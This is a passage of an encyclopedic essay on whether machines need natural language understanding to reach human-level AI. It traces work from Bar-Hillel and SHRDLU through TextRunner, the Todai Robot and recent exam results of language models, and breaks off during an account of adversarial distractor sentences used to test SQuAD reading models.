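# Natural language understanding as a prerequisite for human-level AI

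## What the claim said and what it meant by understanding

Natural language understanding is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) that tries to get programs to work out what ordinary speech and writing mean. Before 2020, many AI researchers thought that human-level AI, a system able to do roughly the range of intellectual work that people do, would not come until machines could understand language. In its simplest form, their argument was that people have written down most of what they know, so a machine that could read would soon know more than any person. But they thought reading required understanding, and understanding required ideas that nobody yet had.

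In *Turing's Dream and the Knowledge Challenge*, Schubert (2006) described a bootstrap problem. Encyclopedias, books and billions of web pages seemed to him an extremely attractive source of knowledge for a machine, but reading them "largely presupposes the general knowledge we are trying to acquire". He estimated that Cyc, a long-running project to enter common knowledge into a computer as formal statements, contained 1.2 million propositions, and guessed that human-level understanding would take ten to a hundred times as many.

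Human readers have a mild form of the same problem. *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) reviews an experiment in which schoolchildren read a text about a soccer match. Third-graders who knew soccer well recalled 54% of the ideas in it, while seventh-graders who didn't know the game recalled 42%, despite four more years of schooling.

### The argument as four premises

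Several claims are tangled together here, and they can fail separately:

1. People have put most of what they know into writing, so a machine that could read well would soon know more than any single person.
2. Reading, in the sense that yields usable knowledge, requires understanding the text. Matching words and phrases is not enough.
3. No machine will reach human-level AI without understanding language.
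4. Understanding language requires new ideas about meaning, reference and how to model the world. More data and more computing, applied to methods already known, will not supply them.

If premises 3 and 4 are both true, human-level AI has to wait for the new ideas.

In the late 2010s, the psychologist Gary Marcus, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the AI researcher Stuart Russell all stated the claim bluntly. Premise 1 mostly gives a motive for building machines that can read. Marcus and Davis observe in *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?* (2019), a chapter of *Rebooting AI*, that medical journals publish about seven thousand papers a day, far more than any doctor can follow. But the premise shows only that reading is a very good way to gain knowledge. Someone could accept it and still expect a machine to reach human level by watching and acting, and to learn language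 late.

The same chapter supports premise 2 with a test of Talk to Books, a program Google released in 2018. The program had indexed the sentences of 100,000 books and answered a question by returning the twenty sentences most similar to it. Marcus and Davis asked who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver, and six of the twenty answers correctly gave Judas. When they changed "30 pieces of silver" to "30 coins", two did. When they also changed "betrayed" to "sold out", none did, though a person who knows the story would hardly notice the rewording.

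Premise 3 has drawn support from two different ideas. Lenci (2023), in *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis*, calls machines that talk like us the Holy Grail of AI, on the ground that language is the quintessence of human intelligence. Schubert reasoned that a machine we could talk with just like a person would be at least our intellectual equal. That inference makes full command of language sufficient for human-level AI, but leaves open whether a machine could get there without it. Premise 3 is hard to deny because much intellectual work consists of reading instructions, contracts and other people's arguments, and a system that couldn't do this would fall short of human level for that reason alone. On that reading, premise 3 is close to true by definition.

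Most of the empirical risk is in premise 4, which could be false even if everything else is true. If someone built a system that reads well by adding data and computing power to known methods, language understanding would still have been necessary, but the breakthrough would not. A defender could always save the premise by calling whatever engineering change came just before the success the missing breakthrough. To be testable, the premise has to specify what the new ideas are about, which is why it includes meaning, reference and modelling the world. The definitions also need some care, because a defender could define understanding so that no program of the relevant sort could ever have it.

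### One sentence, taken apart

Marcus and Davis discuss this sentence in Rebooting AI: "Elsie tried to reach her aunt on the phone, but she didn't answer." People understand it easily, and it is a useful example because each of the field's basic terms names something they do when they read it.

*Form* is the observable side of language: letters, sounds, words and their order. *Meaning* is whatever people use form to convey. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) formalizes one account of meaning. Let E be the set of expressions in a language and I the set of communicative intents, the things a speaker may be trying to convey. Meaning is then a relation M ⊆ E × I, containing the pairs (e, i) where people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding is recovering i from e. The paper distinguishes meaning in this sense from standing meaning, which stays constant across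 all uses of an expression.

Suppose someone asks whether the aunt knows that dinner is off, and gets the Elsie sentence as the reply. Its standing meaning concerns a telephone call. Its intent is "no, she doesn't know yet", which the listener works out from the standing meaning and the question. How one makes these distinctions matters for premise 4. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that Bender and Koller's definition rules out understanding in any system that deals only with forms. Anyone who adopts the definition has settled part of the dispute before running a test. That may be the right way to settle it, but it needs an argument about meaning, and no test score could count against it.

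*Compositionality* is usually defined as the principle that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine its meaning (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Compositionality*, 2004). It explains why "Elsie tried to reach her aunt on the phone" and "Elsie's aunt tried to reach her on the phone" have different callers, although they use nearly the same words. A reader also has to choose the right sense of each word or phrase. "Tried" could mean "put on trial", and "on the phone" could mean "on top of the phone". Marcus and Davis concede that simple statistics will usually pick the right sense here, because the wrong ones are so rare.

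Composition takes a reader only as far as "some female person did not answer", because the standing meaning of the pronoun "she" does not include who she is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* notes that if a language is compositional, what a sentence means cannot depend directly on earlier conversation or on what the speaker had in mind. Philosophers can solve this by making meaning relative to a context, which then supplies the person, but the reader still has to work out which person that is.

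*Reference* is the relation between an expression, such as a name or pronoun, and the thing in the world that it picks out. To understand reference in a sentence about two women, a reader has to link "she" to one of them and connect the name "Elsie" to an actual woman. A stranger who overhears the sentence on a bus can do the linking without knowing who Elsie is. A test question about a pronoun checks only the linking.

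### What settles who "she" is

Marcus and Davis say that readers need two pieces of background knowledge. The first is that someone who makes a phone call reaches the other person only if that person answers. The second is a rule, which they credit to the philosopher H. P. Grice, that people try to give new information and don't repeat the old. "She" is the aunt, because if "she" were Elsie, the second half of the sentence would mean only that a caller didn't answer her own call, which is true of every caller.

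If the sentence instead ends with "but she didn't get an answer", the first twelve words are identical. "She" is now Elsie, though, because the caller is the one in a position to get an answer. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern use the term Winograd schema for a pair of sentences like this, which differ in one or two words and contain an ambiguous reference that is resolved in opposite ways. They wanted an alternative to the Turing test in which the right answer is obvious to people but hard to find from surface cues.

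Knowledge of how calls work belongs to a *world model*, an internal representation of things, their states and how they change, which a system can use to predict or reason. A *situation model* is narrower, a reader's running record of who and what is in a particular text and what has happened to them. Zwaan and Radvansky similarly distinguish a schema of restaurant visits in general from a model of one lunch at one restaurant on one Thursday, and add that readers can use the schema to build the model.

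*The Construction of Situation Models in Narrative Comprehension* proposes that readers connect events along five dimensions, namely time, space, protagonist, causality and intentionality. For the Elsie sentence a record of that kind would look something like this:

| Dimension | What the reader records |
|---|---|
| Time | The call came first, the silence after it, and both are past |
| Space | Elsie and her aunt were probably in different places |
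| Protagonist | Two women, a niece and her aunt |
| Causality | The two did not talk, because the aunt didn't pick up |
| Intentionality | Elsie wanted to talk to her aunt |

Hardly any of this is stated in the text. A reader who has the record can also answer questions about things that never happened, such as whether the two would have talked if the aunt had been at home.

The two endings give almost the same record, because "she" refers to a different woman in each but the event is the same failed call. In a 1972 experiment that Zwaan and Radvansky recount, Bransford, Barclay and Franks read people sentences such as "Three turtles rested on a floating log, and a fish swam beneath them". Many listeners later believed they had heard "beneath it". Both versions describe the same scene, because a fish that swims under turtles on a log also swims under the log. When the turtles rested *beside*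 the log, changing "them" to "it" changed the scene, and people rarely made the mistake. They had remembered the situation rather than the wording. I would expect people to mix up the two Elsie endings in memory as well, but this is a guess based on the turtle experiment.

*Grounding* is the connection between a system's internal symbols, or its vectors (lists of numbers that stand for words or passages), and the things they are about. Most people connect the word "phone" to objects they have held and heard ringing. Among the most disputed questions in the subject is whether a program that has processed the word only in text has any such connection, perhaps indirectly through the people who wrote the text.

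### Behaviour, insides and the world

The programs at issue today are language models. A language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of a text, so it can continue a passage or answer a question. Given the Elsie sentence up to "didn't", it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, including "answer" and "get". Most current models use a neural network design called the transformer.

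One way to test whether such a program understands the sentence is to ask it who didn't answer, then change the ending and ask again. Behavioural tests like this are the easiest to run. But the Elsie sentence has been in print since 2019, so a model's training data may include both the question and its answer. A right answer would be stronger evidence of understanding if the test used new names, a doorbell instead of the phone, or the kind of rewording that made Judas disappear.

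Researchers can also look inside a system for something that works as a record of the failed call. They do this with probes, small classifiers that learn to read a given fact off a model's internal activations. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) defines understanding by what is inside the system. It holds that a system understands a domain if and only if it has a "structure-sensitive mental model" that helps it predict and compress the data of that domain. Good explanations and correct answers on hard cases are then only signs of understanding. The paper considers these signs reliable because it is difficult, "at least for human agents", to produce them consistently without the mental model, and the restriction to humans matters a lot when judging machines.

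People do not always build the model either. Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *What does it mean to understand language?* that the brain's language regions reach only a shallow understanding, and that a deep one requires passing information to other regions that model minds, objects and places. The language regions respond about as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about walking a dog in the park. Casto and colleagues compare shallow understanding to that of early language models that learned from text alone, and suggest it may be all that half-listening to one's spouse requires. The best evidence that information is passed on comes from regions that people use to think about beliefs. These respond when someone reads a story about what a character believes, but not when the story calls for a logically similar inference about a physical thing.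 Casto and colleagues concede that strong evidence so far covers very few brain systems, and that researchers have no agreed way to measure depth of understanding from behaviour.

The connection to the world still has to be tested, for instance by seeing whether a system can pick out the phone from the objects on a table. Correct answers about pronouns, however many, would not show this connection. Bender and Koller's definition emphasizes it because communicative intents are about something outside language.

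Which of these matters depends on the premise. A program that could answer any reasonable question about any book would deliver what premise 1 promised, whether or not its word "phone" connects to phones. Someone who denies that the program understands could be right about grounding, but premise 4 would still be false in the sense that matters for human-level AI. Premise 4 holds in that sense only if the missing connection leaves the program unable to do some task.

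## Programs built to understand text, 1960 to 2016

The idea that a machine needs knowledge of the world to handle language took shape in research on machine translation. In the 1950s many people in that field expected that computers would soon translate scientific papers without human help. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, argued that this would not happen in the foreseeable future. His main evidence was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a little story in which a boy named John looks for his toy box and finds it.

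Suppose "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. A translator of "The box was in the pen," where the box is a child's toy box, has to pick one, and every competent reader picks the enclosure without thinking. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would let a computer do the same. Readers rely on the relative sizes of toy boxes, playpens and writing pens, which no dictionary or program of the time contained. Nearby words don't help much either. A program that chose the writing tool whenever it saw "inkstand" would get "The pen was in the inkstand" right but "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

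Bar-Hillel was answering Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had done much to start machine translation research. Weaver had suggested that looking at N words on either side of an ambiguous word would settle its meaning, if N was large enough. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they bring their own knowledge to those words, and that Weaver had wrongly assumed it would also work for computers.

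Colleagues who heard the argument usually asked why nobody could just give the machine the knowledge. Bar-Hillel thought this "utterly chimerical", since the machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, but nobody had a serious proposal for getting a machine to do so in the same circumstances.

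The playpen argument has held up, and premise 2 rests on something like it, since choosing the right meaning takes facts that the text leaves out. The encyclopedia argument is weaker. Any program that can do arithmetic can derive "fewer than nine" from "eight", so an infinity of facts is no obstacle in itself. The hard part is working out which facts matter to the sentence. Bar-Hillel also admitted that he had no idea how often sentences like his occur, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. He advised keeping a human editor, because a system that sometimes fails on such sentences can't claim the quality of a human translator. But Bar-Hillel (1962) went further and described a growing minority who thought the field had reached an impasse that only "a radical change in the whole approach" would end. Their view is close to premise 4 and came more than half a century before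 Marcus, Davis and Russell.

### A tabletop and a restaurant

Around 1970 Terry Winograd, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote SHRDLU, a program that had the kind of knowledge Bar-Hillel had asked for, about a world small enough to describe completely. The world was a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids, a box and a robot arm. The user typed commands and questions in English.

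Take the command "Pick up a big red block". SHRDLU first parsed it, which means that it worked out the grammar: the sentence is a command, the verb is "pick up", and the object is the noun phrase "a big red block". It then turned the phrase into a procedure. Winograd had defined words by what the program should do with them, so the noun phrase became a search through the list of objects for some x with

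block(x) ∧ red(x) ∧ big(x)

and the word "a" meant that any such x would do. "Pick up" became a goal, namely that the arm should hold x. To reach it the program had to plan. The arm can only grasp a block with nothing on top, and a green block was sitting on the red one. So the program set itself the smaller goal of clearing the red block, found an empty space, moved the green block there, lifted the red one and replied "OK". The command hadn't mentioned a green block at all.

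The program also used its model of the table to work out what words referred to. When the user asked for "the pyramid" and there were several, it replied that it didn't know which one the user meant. It kept a record of its goals, so it could explain afterwards why it had moved something. The blocks were simulated, but it is hard to say what else the program lacked within that scene.

But the success depended on a scene that could be described completely. Winograd's database held every object with its colour, shape and position, so the program could treat anything missing from it as false. This assumption fails for almost all text about the real world. The definition of "pick up" was a small program about an arm and a block, and would not work for picking up a friend from the station or picking up Spanish. Someone would have had to write new procedures for those meanings and check that they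 worked with all the old ones. Winograd later gave up this line of work.

More than thirty years after SHRDLU, Schubert found that programs had still achieved truly knowledge-dependent understanding only in what he called micro-domains, such as booking flights or repairing simple devices. Within a micro-domain, a designer can write rules that match certain word patterns and use them to fill in a form. Each new domain needs its own engineering, and a system becomes unreliable near the limits of its domain.

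In the 1970s, Roger Schank and Robert Abelson at Yale University proposed that people store their knowledge of everyday life partly as *scripts*. A script is a standard sequence of events in a familiar situation, with roles and props to fill in. The restaurant script has roles for a customer, a waiter, a cook and a cashier, and its props are a menu, food, a bill and money. The customer starts out hungry and able to pay. He enters, sits down, orders, eats, pays, and leaves less hungry and with less money.

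Suppose a program with this script reads that John went to a restaurant, ordered lobster, paid and left. The first sentence activates the script and puts John in the customer's role. The program then matches the other sentences to events in the sequence and infers that the events in between also happened. So it can answer that John ate lobster and that a waiter probably brought it, though neither fact is in the story. John Searle later used his Chinese Room argument to deny that such a program understands anything, and he aimed it at Schank's work in particular.

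A script helps only when the program selects the right one and the story sticks to it. A story in which someone enters a restaurant may be about a burglary, for example. FRUMP, a news-skimming program from the same group, used simplified scripts. It is remembered for a headline about the Pope's death shaking the Western Hemisphere, which it summarized as an earthquake. In a harder example from Schubert, a driver comes up behind a truck carrying concrete pipes and sees a man crouching on them, cutting the straps that hold them. Readers immediately see what may happen and aren't surprised when the driver brakes and swerves. Nobody has a script for this, so readers combine what they know about straps, weight, motion and traffic, perhaps for the first time.

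Jerry Hobbs and colleagues developed a more flexible method in the early 1990s, which Schubert thought promising. Their program interprets a sentence by trying to prove it from stored facts. It may assume missing facts, but each assumption adds a penalty, and the program looks for the proof with the lowest total. For Bar-Hillel's sentence, reading "pen" as a writing tool would require assuming either a gigantic pen or a minute toy box, which should carry a large penalty. Reading it as a playpen requires no unusual assumption, so the program reaches the right answer, provided someone has entered the sizes of these objects. Schubert objected that the logic was too simple and left out the beliefs, goals and obligations of the people in a story.

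### Encoding a textbook

If programs lacked knowledge, one remedy was to pay people to write it down. Project Halo, funded from the early 2000s by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company Vulcan, tried this with school science. In its pilot, three teams separately translated the same part of a chemistry textbook into formal logic. Their systems then answered exam questions the teams had not seen and explained the answers. This worked to a degree, but specialists had to go through the text page by page, deciding how to express each statement so that a program could reason with it. This made the method too expensive for even one whole textbook. Later phases tried to build tools that would let science teachers enter the knowledge themselves.

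A biology knowledge base from the same project gives some idea of the labour. It covered only three topics: cell division, the copying of DNA and the making of proteins. *Machine Reading as a Process of Partial Question-Answering* (Clark and Harrison, 2010) reports about 250 biological concepts, on top of a library of about 500 general ones, with 120 relations and roughly 2,000 axioms.

In *Learning by Reading*, Barker, Agashe and colleagues (2007) brought together researchers on sentence analysis and researchers on formal knowledge to build a prototype of a system that would read unrestricted text on a topic, build a model of the topic and reason over it. They thought that language processing had so far extracted only a limited form of meaning from sentences, while the knowledge researchers had shown that programs can reason over models of interesting subjects once they have them. The prototype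 was an attempt to combine the two kinds of work and set a baseline for later systems.

Clark and Harrison's program interprets text by checking it against a knowledge base. One test paragraph, about a stage of cell division, mentions "the mitotic spindle, consisting of microtubules". The program treats this as a question and checks whether the knowledge base supports it. Because "consists of" can mean several things, the program looks for any relation between spindles and microtubules before choosing a meaning. The search uses about 12 million paraphrase rules, such as the rule that if X is found in Y then X is inside Y. It finds that the spindle has microtubules as parts, and the program takes this to be what the phrase means here. In the same way, it reads "the spindle forms" as the creation of a spindle, rather than in the sense of people forming a team. When a search fails, the program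 treats the statement as a new fact and guesses its meaning from about 100 hand-written rules and from how common each sense of a word is.

So the program works best when a text contains little new information. Clark and Harrison explicitly assumed that the knowledge base already contained most of what the text said, and they proposed using the program to suggest to a human engineer what to add. This working system has Schubert's bootstrap problem, because it has no known facts to start from when a paragraph covers an unfamiliar subject.

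At the workshop where they presented this, the two approaches people had tried were called "broad and shallow" and "narrow and deep". The organizers thought the shallow systems could hardly reason and the deep ones depended far too much on their domain.

### Reading the whole web

The best-known shallow systems came from the University of Washington. In 2006 Oren Etzioni, Michele Banko and Michael Cafarella called on AI researchers to take up *machine reading*, the automatic, unsupervised understanding of text. In *Open Information Extraction at Web Scale*, Etzioni starts from the same shortage of knowledge as Schubert and argues that AI needs so much knowledge that acquiring it has to be automatic. He lists Cyc, volunteers and online games among the sources people had tried.

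Earlier programs could extract facts from text, but only for relations that a person had chosen in advance. To teach a program to collect company appointments, someone labelled sentences such as "Mary was named to the post of CFO", and the program learned clues like "was named to". Each new relation required new labelled sentences, and processing D documents for R relations took work proportional to D × R. *Open information extraction* does not need a list of relations. The program reads the documents once and extracts whatever relations it finds, so the work grows only with D.

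TextRunner was the first system to do this at the scale of the web. One of Etzioni's examples is the sentence "Tim Berners-Lee is credited with having invented the WWW". The program goes through it roughly like this:

1. It finds the noun phrases, "Tim Berners-Lee" and "the WWW", and takes them as the two things related.
2. It decides which of the words in between express the relation. A statistical model called a conditional random field labels each word, taking the neighbouring labels into account. The model uses general features of a sentence and ignores the identity of particular words, so it can deal with a verb it has never met. It learned from 180,000 examples that the researchers had obtained without labelling them by hand.
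3. It outputs a triple, invented(Tim Berners-Lee, WWW).
4. It counts how many separate sentences yield the same triple, merges synonyms, estimates the probability that the triple is right, and stores it in an index that people can search.

In *Open Information Extraction from the Web* (2007), Banko, Cafarella and colleagues ran TextRunner on nine million web pages. On comparable extractions it made 33% fewer errors than KnowItAll, the group's earlier system, which had to be given the relations in advance. The 11 million most probable triples contained over a million concrete facts and more than 6.5 million abstract assertions. The number of distinct extractions later reached a billion. Etzioni puts the peak precision at 0.9, meaning about nine in ten of the best extractions were right, but recall was low, so the program missed much of what the pages contained.

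From the sentence "The cost of the war against Iraq has risen above 500 billion dollars", TextRunner extracted the claim that Iraq is above 500 billion dollars. This was a failure of compositionality, because the program joined the nearest noun phrases on each side of the verb, although the subject was the cost. TextRunner also recorded that Al Gore invented the internet, but in that case it had correctly extracted a false claim from its source.

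Etzioni uses redundancy to catch bad extractions. A triple that appears in many independent sentences is more likely to be right, and he reports that a statistical model of this effect was 15 times as accurate as earlier work. Counting filters out many accidents like the one about Iraq, but it helps much less with the Al Gore error, because people also repeat popular falsehoods. In Etzioni's error analysis, 13% of TextRunner's relations were incoherent and 7% were uninformative. Its successor, ReVerb, required each relation to be a verb phrase of a simple form that occurs with many different pairs of things. This removed phrases like "is offering only modest greenhouse gas reductions at" and gave more than 1.5 million relations.

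A store like this would not have helped Bar-Hillel much. From his sentence such a program extracts was in(the box, the pen), which is true but doesn't show which sense of "pen" is meant. Schubert's group had run into the same limit with another method. They had derived over two million general propositions from large collections of text, for example that a person may believe a proposition or that children may live with relatives. He thought these could guide a parser, but saw that they lacked the conditional, if-then knowledge that reasoning requires. Etzioni's group did build inference on top of their triples, and he described inference as part of machine reading. He also warned that machine reading isn't human reading, and told his audience to remember computer chess, presumably because chess programs became very strong without playing the way people do.

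Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University started NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, in 2010 with a fixed set of categories and relations, about 500 relations by Etzioni's count, and a few examples of each. NELL ran continuously, using the examples to learn phrases that signal a relation, using those phrases to find more examples, and then learning from the new examples. Because it learned from its own output, an early error could lead to more. NELL once classified internet cookies as baked goods, then did the same with computer files because people delete both. Constraints between categories and occasional human corrections reduced such errors, but someone who understood the words still had to notice them.

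IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and Etzioni lists it among the results of machine reading. For each clue it generated many possible answers, searched its stored texts for evidence on each, scored the evidence with a large number of separate programs, and answered only if the combined confidence was high enough. This method works very well for finding facts that somebody has written down. In one final round, the category was US cities and the clue asked for a city whose two largest airports are named after a hero and a battle of the Second World War. Watson answered Toronto instead of Chicago. Most people who didn't know the answer would still have named an American city.

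### The Todai Robot

Japan's National Institute of Informatics ran the most public test of the claim. In 2011 the mathematician Noriko Arai started the Todai Robot Project there ("Todai" is short for the University of Tokyo). NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013) lists the project's two targets, a high score on the national university admissions test by 2016 and a pass in the University of Tokyo's own entrance exam in 2021. An exam suited the purpose because it tests many abilities together and produces a score that people can compare with real students' marks. Different teams worked on different subjects.

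The mathematics system was the most ambitious piece of classical AI in the project. It translated the text of a problem into a logical formula, solved the formula with computer algebra and wrote out the answer. Fujitsu's researchers built much of the solver, whose main tool was *quantifier elimination* (Fujitsu, 2016). This method replaces a statement about some unknown number with an equivalent one that does not mention it. For example, "some real number x satisfies x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² − 4c ≥ 0. The general method covers only polynomial equations and inequalities, so the team had to find ways to rewrite problems about sines and cosines. The language side needed large handmade dictionaries, which took six years to make, Arai told the podcast ACM ByteCast (2023).

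In 2016 the robot took a mock version of the national test. *センター試験模試 6 科目で偏差値 50 以上* (2016), a press release from the National Institute of Informatics, reports deviation values of 50 or more in six subjects. The deviation value is the usual Japanese scale for exam results, on which 50 is average and ten points are one standard deviation.

| Subject (full marks) | Robot | Average student | Deviation value |
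|---|---|---|---|
| World history (100) | 77 | 44.8 | 66.3 |
| Physics (100) | 62 | 45.8 | 59.0 |
| Mathematics IA (100) | 70 | 54.4 | 57.8 |
| Mathematics IIB (100) | 59 | 46.5 | 55.5 |
| Japanese history (100) | 52 | 47.3 | 52.9 |
| English, written (200) | 95 | 92.9 | 50.5 |
| Japanese (200) | 96 | 96.8 | 49.7 |
| English, listening (50) | 14 | 26.3 | 36.2 |

The robot scored 525 out of 950, a deviation value of 57.1. That gave it at least an 80% chance of admission to some department at 535 of Japan's 756 universities, though at only 23 of the 172 national and public ones. It did best in subjects where answers depend on a stored fact or a calculation, and was about average in Japanese and written English, where candidates mostly have to follow a passage.

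People had also helped with some of the reading. In physics they translated the problems into a formal notation, so the score of 62 measures only the solving. In the two mathematics papers they added missing dictionary entries and corrected some ambiguities. Without this help the robot would have scored 43 in each. However, the robot also sat a mock of the University of Tokyo's own mathematics paper for science students, with no human help. It solved four of six problems completely and scored 80 out of 120, while the average student scored 30.8.

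Even so, the project gave up its main goal that November. The Japan Times (2016) reported that the robot's total score was nearly the same as the year before, and that the team had found a limit in its ability to understand various kinds of question. Arai said this was because AI is bad at questions that need "the ability to grasp meaning in a broad spectrum". The University of Tokyo requires much higher marks than the robot was getting, and the team no longer expected to reach them by steady improvement. For anyone who believed premise 4, this was strong confirmation, because a large, well-organized effort had combined the best available methods and still fallen short on understanding.

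The English team continued its work, and three years later it applied XLNet, a new kind of model pretrained on a huge amount of text, to the 2019 national test. The National Institute of Informatics' *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam* reports that XLNet scored 154 out of 200 with little adaptation, a deviation value of 57.0. With the team's own methods added, it scored 185, a deviation value of 64.1. The robot had only been average in written English in 2016, though the two years' exams were different.

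Some of the additions had little to do with understanding. The team used dictionaries for pronunciation questions. Another type of question asks the candidate to find the sentence that doesn't belong in a passage. XLNet at first got only 6 of 15 of these right, but it got all 15 after the team trained it on passages whose sentences a program had reordered. The team still listed leaflets, advertisements, charts and ordinary conversations as things their system could not read well. Arai told the podcast in 2023 that ChatGPT and the Todai Robot might pass the Tokyo exam together, with the robot supplying the mathematical reasoning.

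LifePrompt, an AI company in Tokyo, has tested new language models on the University of Tokyo entrance exam each year. Inquirer Plus reports that ChatGPT 4 fell short of the minimum passing score in 2024 and that OpenAI's o1 passed in 2025. In spring 2026 the company gave that year's papers to ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, and teachers from Kawaijuku, a large chain of exam schools, marked written answers. The model scored 503 out of 550 on the science papers and 452 on the humanities papers, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026). The best human candidate for the most competitive science course scored 453. Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* reports, citing the newspaper Nikkei, that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 496 on the same science papers. These models came out before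 the exam, so they can't have learned the answers from it.

ChatGPT scored 90% in English but only 25% on essay questions in subjects like world history, where a candidate writes several hundred characters connecting events across countries or centuries. The Todai Robot had also scored low on such questions. In a 2016 mock of the university's world history paper, it got 3 marks out of 20 on the long essay and 16 out of 60 overall. But the students who sat that mock averaged only 14.5 out of 60, or 24%. Japanese examiners mark these essays severely, so ChatGPT's 25% might be an ordinary human result, but confirming that would require the 2026 candidates' marks on the same essays.

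## Reading tests and the shortcuts behind their scores, 2015 to 2021

An entrance exam like the Todai Robot's has far too few questions to teach a neural network to read. Around 2015, researchers began to build much larger tests, or benchmarks, by paying people online to write the questions. Systems learn from a training set and are scored on a test set of unseen questions, which the same people usually wrote in the same way. Each system gets a single score, so systems are easy to rank, and the makers often reported a human score for comparison. By early 2021, models had passed the human score on several of the best-known benchmarks. But other researchers kept finding *shortcuts*, surface cues that let a system answer correctly without the ability the makers wanted to measure.

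### Questions about Wikipedia paragraphs

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset in *SQuAD*. They thought earlier reading tests were either good but too small, like one with 660 short stories, or large but artificial. One test from 2015, for example, had 1.4 million questions that a program had made by deleting names from summaries of news stories. Those questions needed less reasoning than people had thought.

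For SQuAD, crowd workers wrote 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. They had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions and highlight each answer in the text, so every answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph. Rajpurkar and colleagues told them to use their own words in the questions and disabled copying and pasting. One question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the paragraph has the phrase "falls under gravity". To answer "gravity", a reader has to see that "under" introduces a cause here, not a place. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 192 questions by hand. Of these, 64% differed in grammar from the sentence containing the answer and 33% required recognizing a synonym, but only 14% required combining several sentences.

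They scored answers in two ways. Exact match gives a point only if the answer is identical to one of the workers' answers, apart from punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit. If P is the share of the system's words that also occur in the worker's answer, and R is the share of the worker's words that occur in the system's, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a system answers "monsoon trough" and the worker highlighted "movement of the monsoon trough", the system scores 0.67 on F1 and 0 on exact match. The scoring ignores "the", so precision is 1 and recall is 2/4.

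Each question in SQuAD's test set had at least three answers from different workers, and Rajpurkar and colleagues calculated the human score by marking the second answer against the others. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, and most of their errors were disagreements about where an answer starts and ends. For a revised version of the test, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives human scores of 82.304 and 91.221 on the same two measures. The scoring method made a big difference. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival test, reports a human F1 of 80.7% on SQuAD, where SQuAD's makers had reported 90.5%.

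In January 2018 Alibaba and Microsoft both claimed that their models had outscored people. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) reported an exact-match score of 82.44 for Alibaba's model, and an article from The Verge, reproduced on Downes.ca, reported 82.6 for Microsoft's. Microsoft announced that its system could answer questions about a document "as well as a human". Both models beat the human score of 82.304 by at most 0.3 points, much less than the difference between the two ways of measuring people. Exact match also favours a model trained on tens of thousands of workers' answers, because the model can learn where workers usually stop highlighting, while a worker has never seen anyone else's answers.

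The people in the comparison weren't trying very hard either. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) found that workers were paid six cents per answer and were supposed to spend about 24 seconds on each. The human score also fell when one worker gave "Edinburgh" as the home of the Scottish Parliament and two others gave "Scottish Parliament building". Yoav Goldberg, a language researcher at Bar-Ilan University, told The Verge that the human score was meant to assess the quality of the data.

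Microsoft's model made some mistakes that few careful readers would make. The Associated Press article *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines* (2018) described a question about which Carolina Panthers player made the most interceptions in 2015. The passage gave the numbers, but the model picked a player with four over one with seven. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that computers were still a long way from reading general text as people do. Percy Liang, one of SQuAD's makers, told The Verge that a model asked when someone was born will just look for dates in the passage.

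In November 2018, Marcus and Davis tested a leading model of this kind, as they describe in Rebooting AI. They gave it a passage from a children's novel in which a boy called Almanzo finds a wallet and returns it to its owner, Mr. Thompson. The model correctly answered how much money was in the wallet and whose it was. But it answered "counted the money" when asked what was in the wallet, and named Mr. Thompson when asked who found it. Marcus and Davis also wanted a reader to be able to explain why Mr. Thompson slapped his pocket. No stretch of the passage gives the reason, so a SQuAD-style system couldn't have answered that question even if it understood the story.

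### A quarterback who was never in the story

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, had already shown how much SQuAD models relied on matching words. They added one misleading sentence to the end of a paragraph and asked the same question again. Their method, with one of their examples, was:

1. Change key words in the question to related words or opposites. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
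2. Choose a false answer of the same type as the true one, in this case "Central Park".
3. Use about 50 hand-written rules to turn the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Pay crowd workers to fix the grammar and reject any sentence that conflicts with the true answer.

One question was "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" The answer in the paragraph was John Elway. Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the paragraph, and a model that had correctly answered John Elway then answered Jeff Dean.

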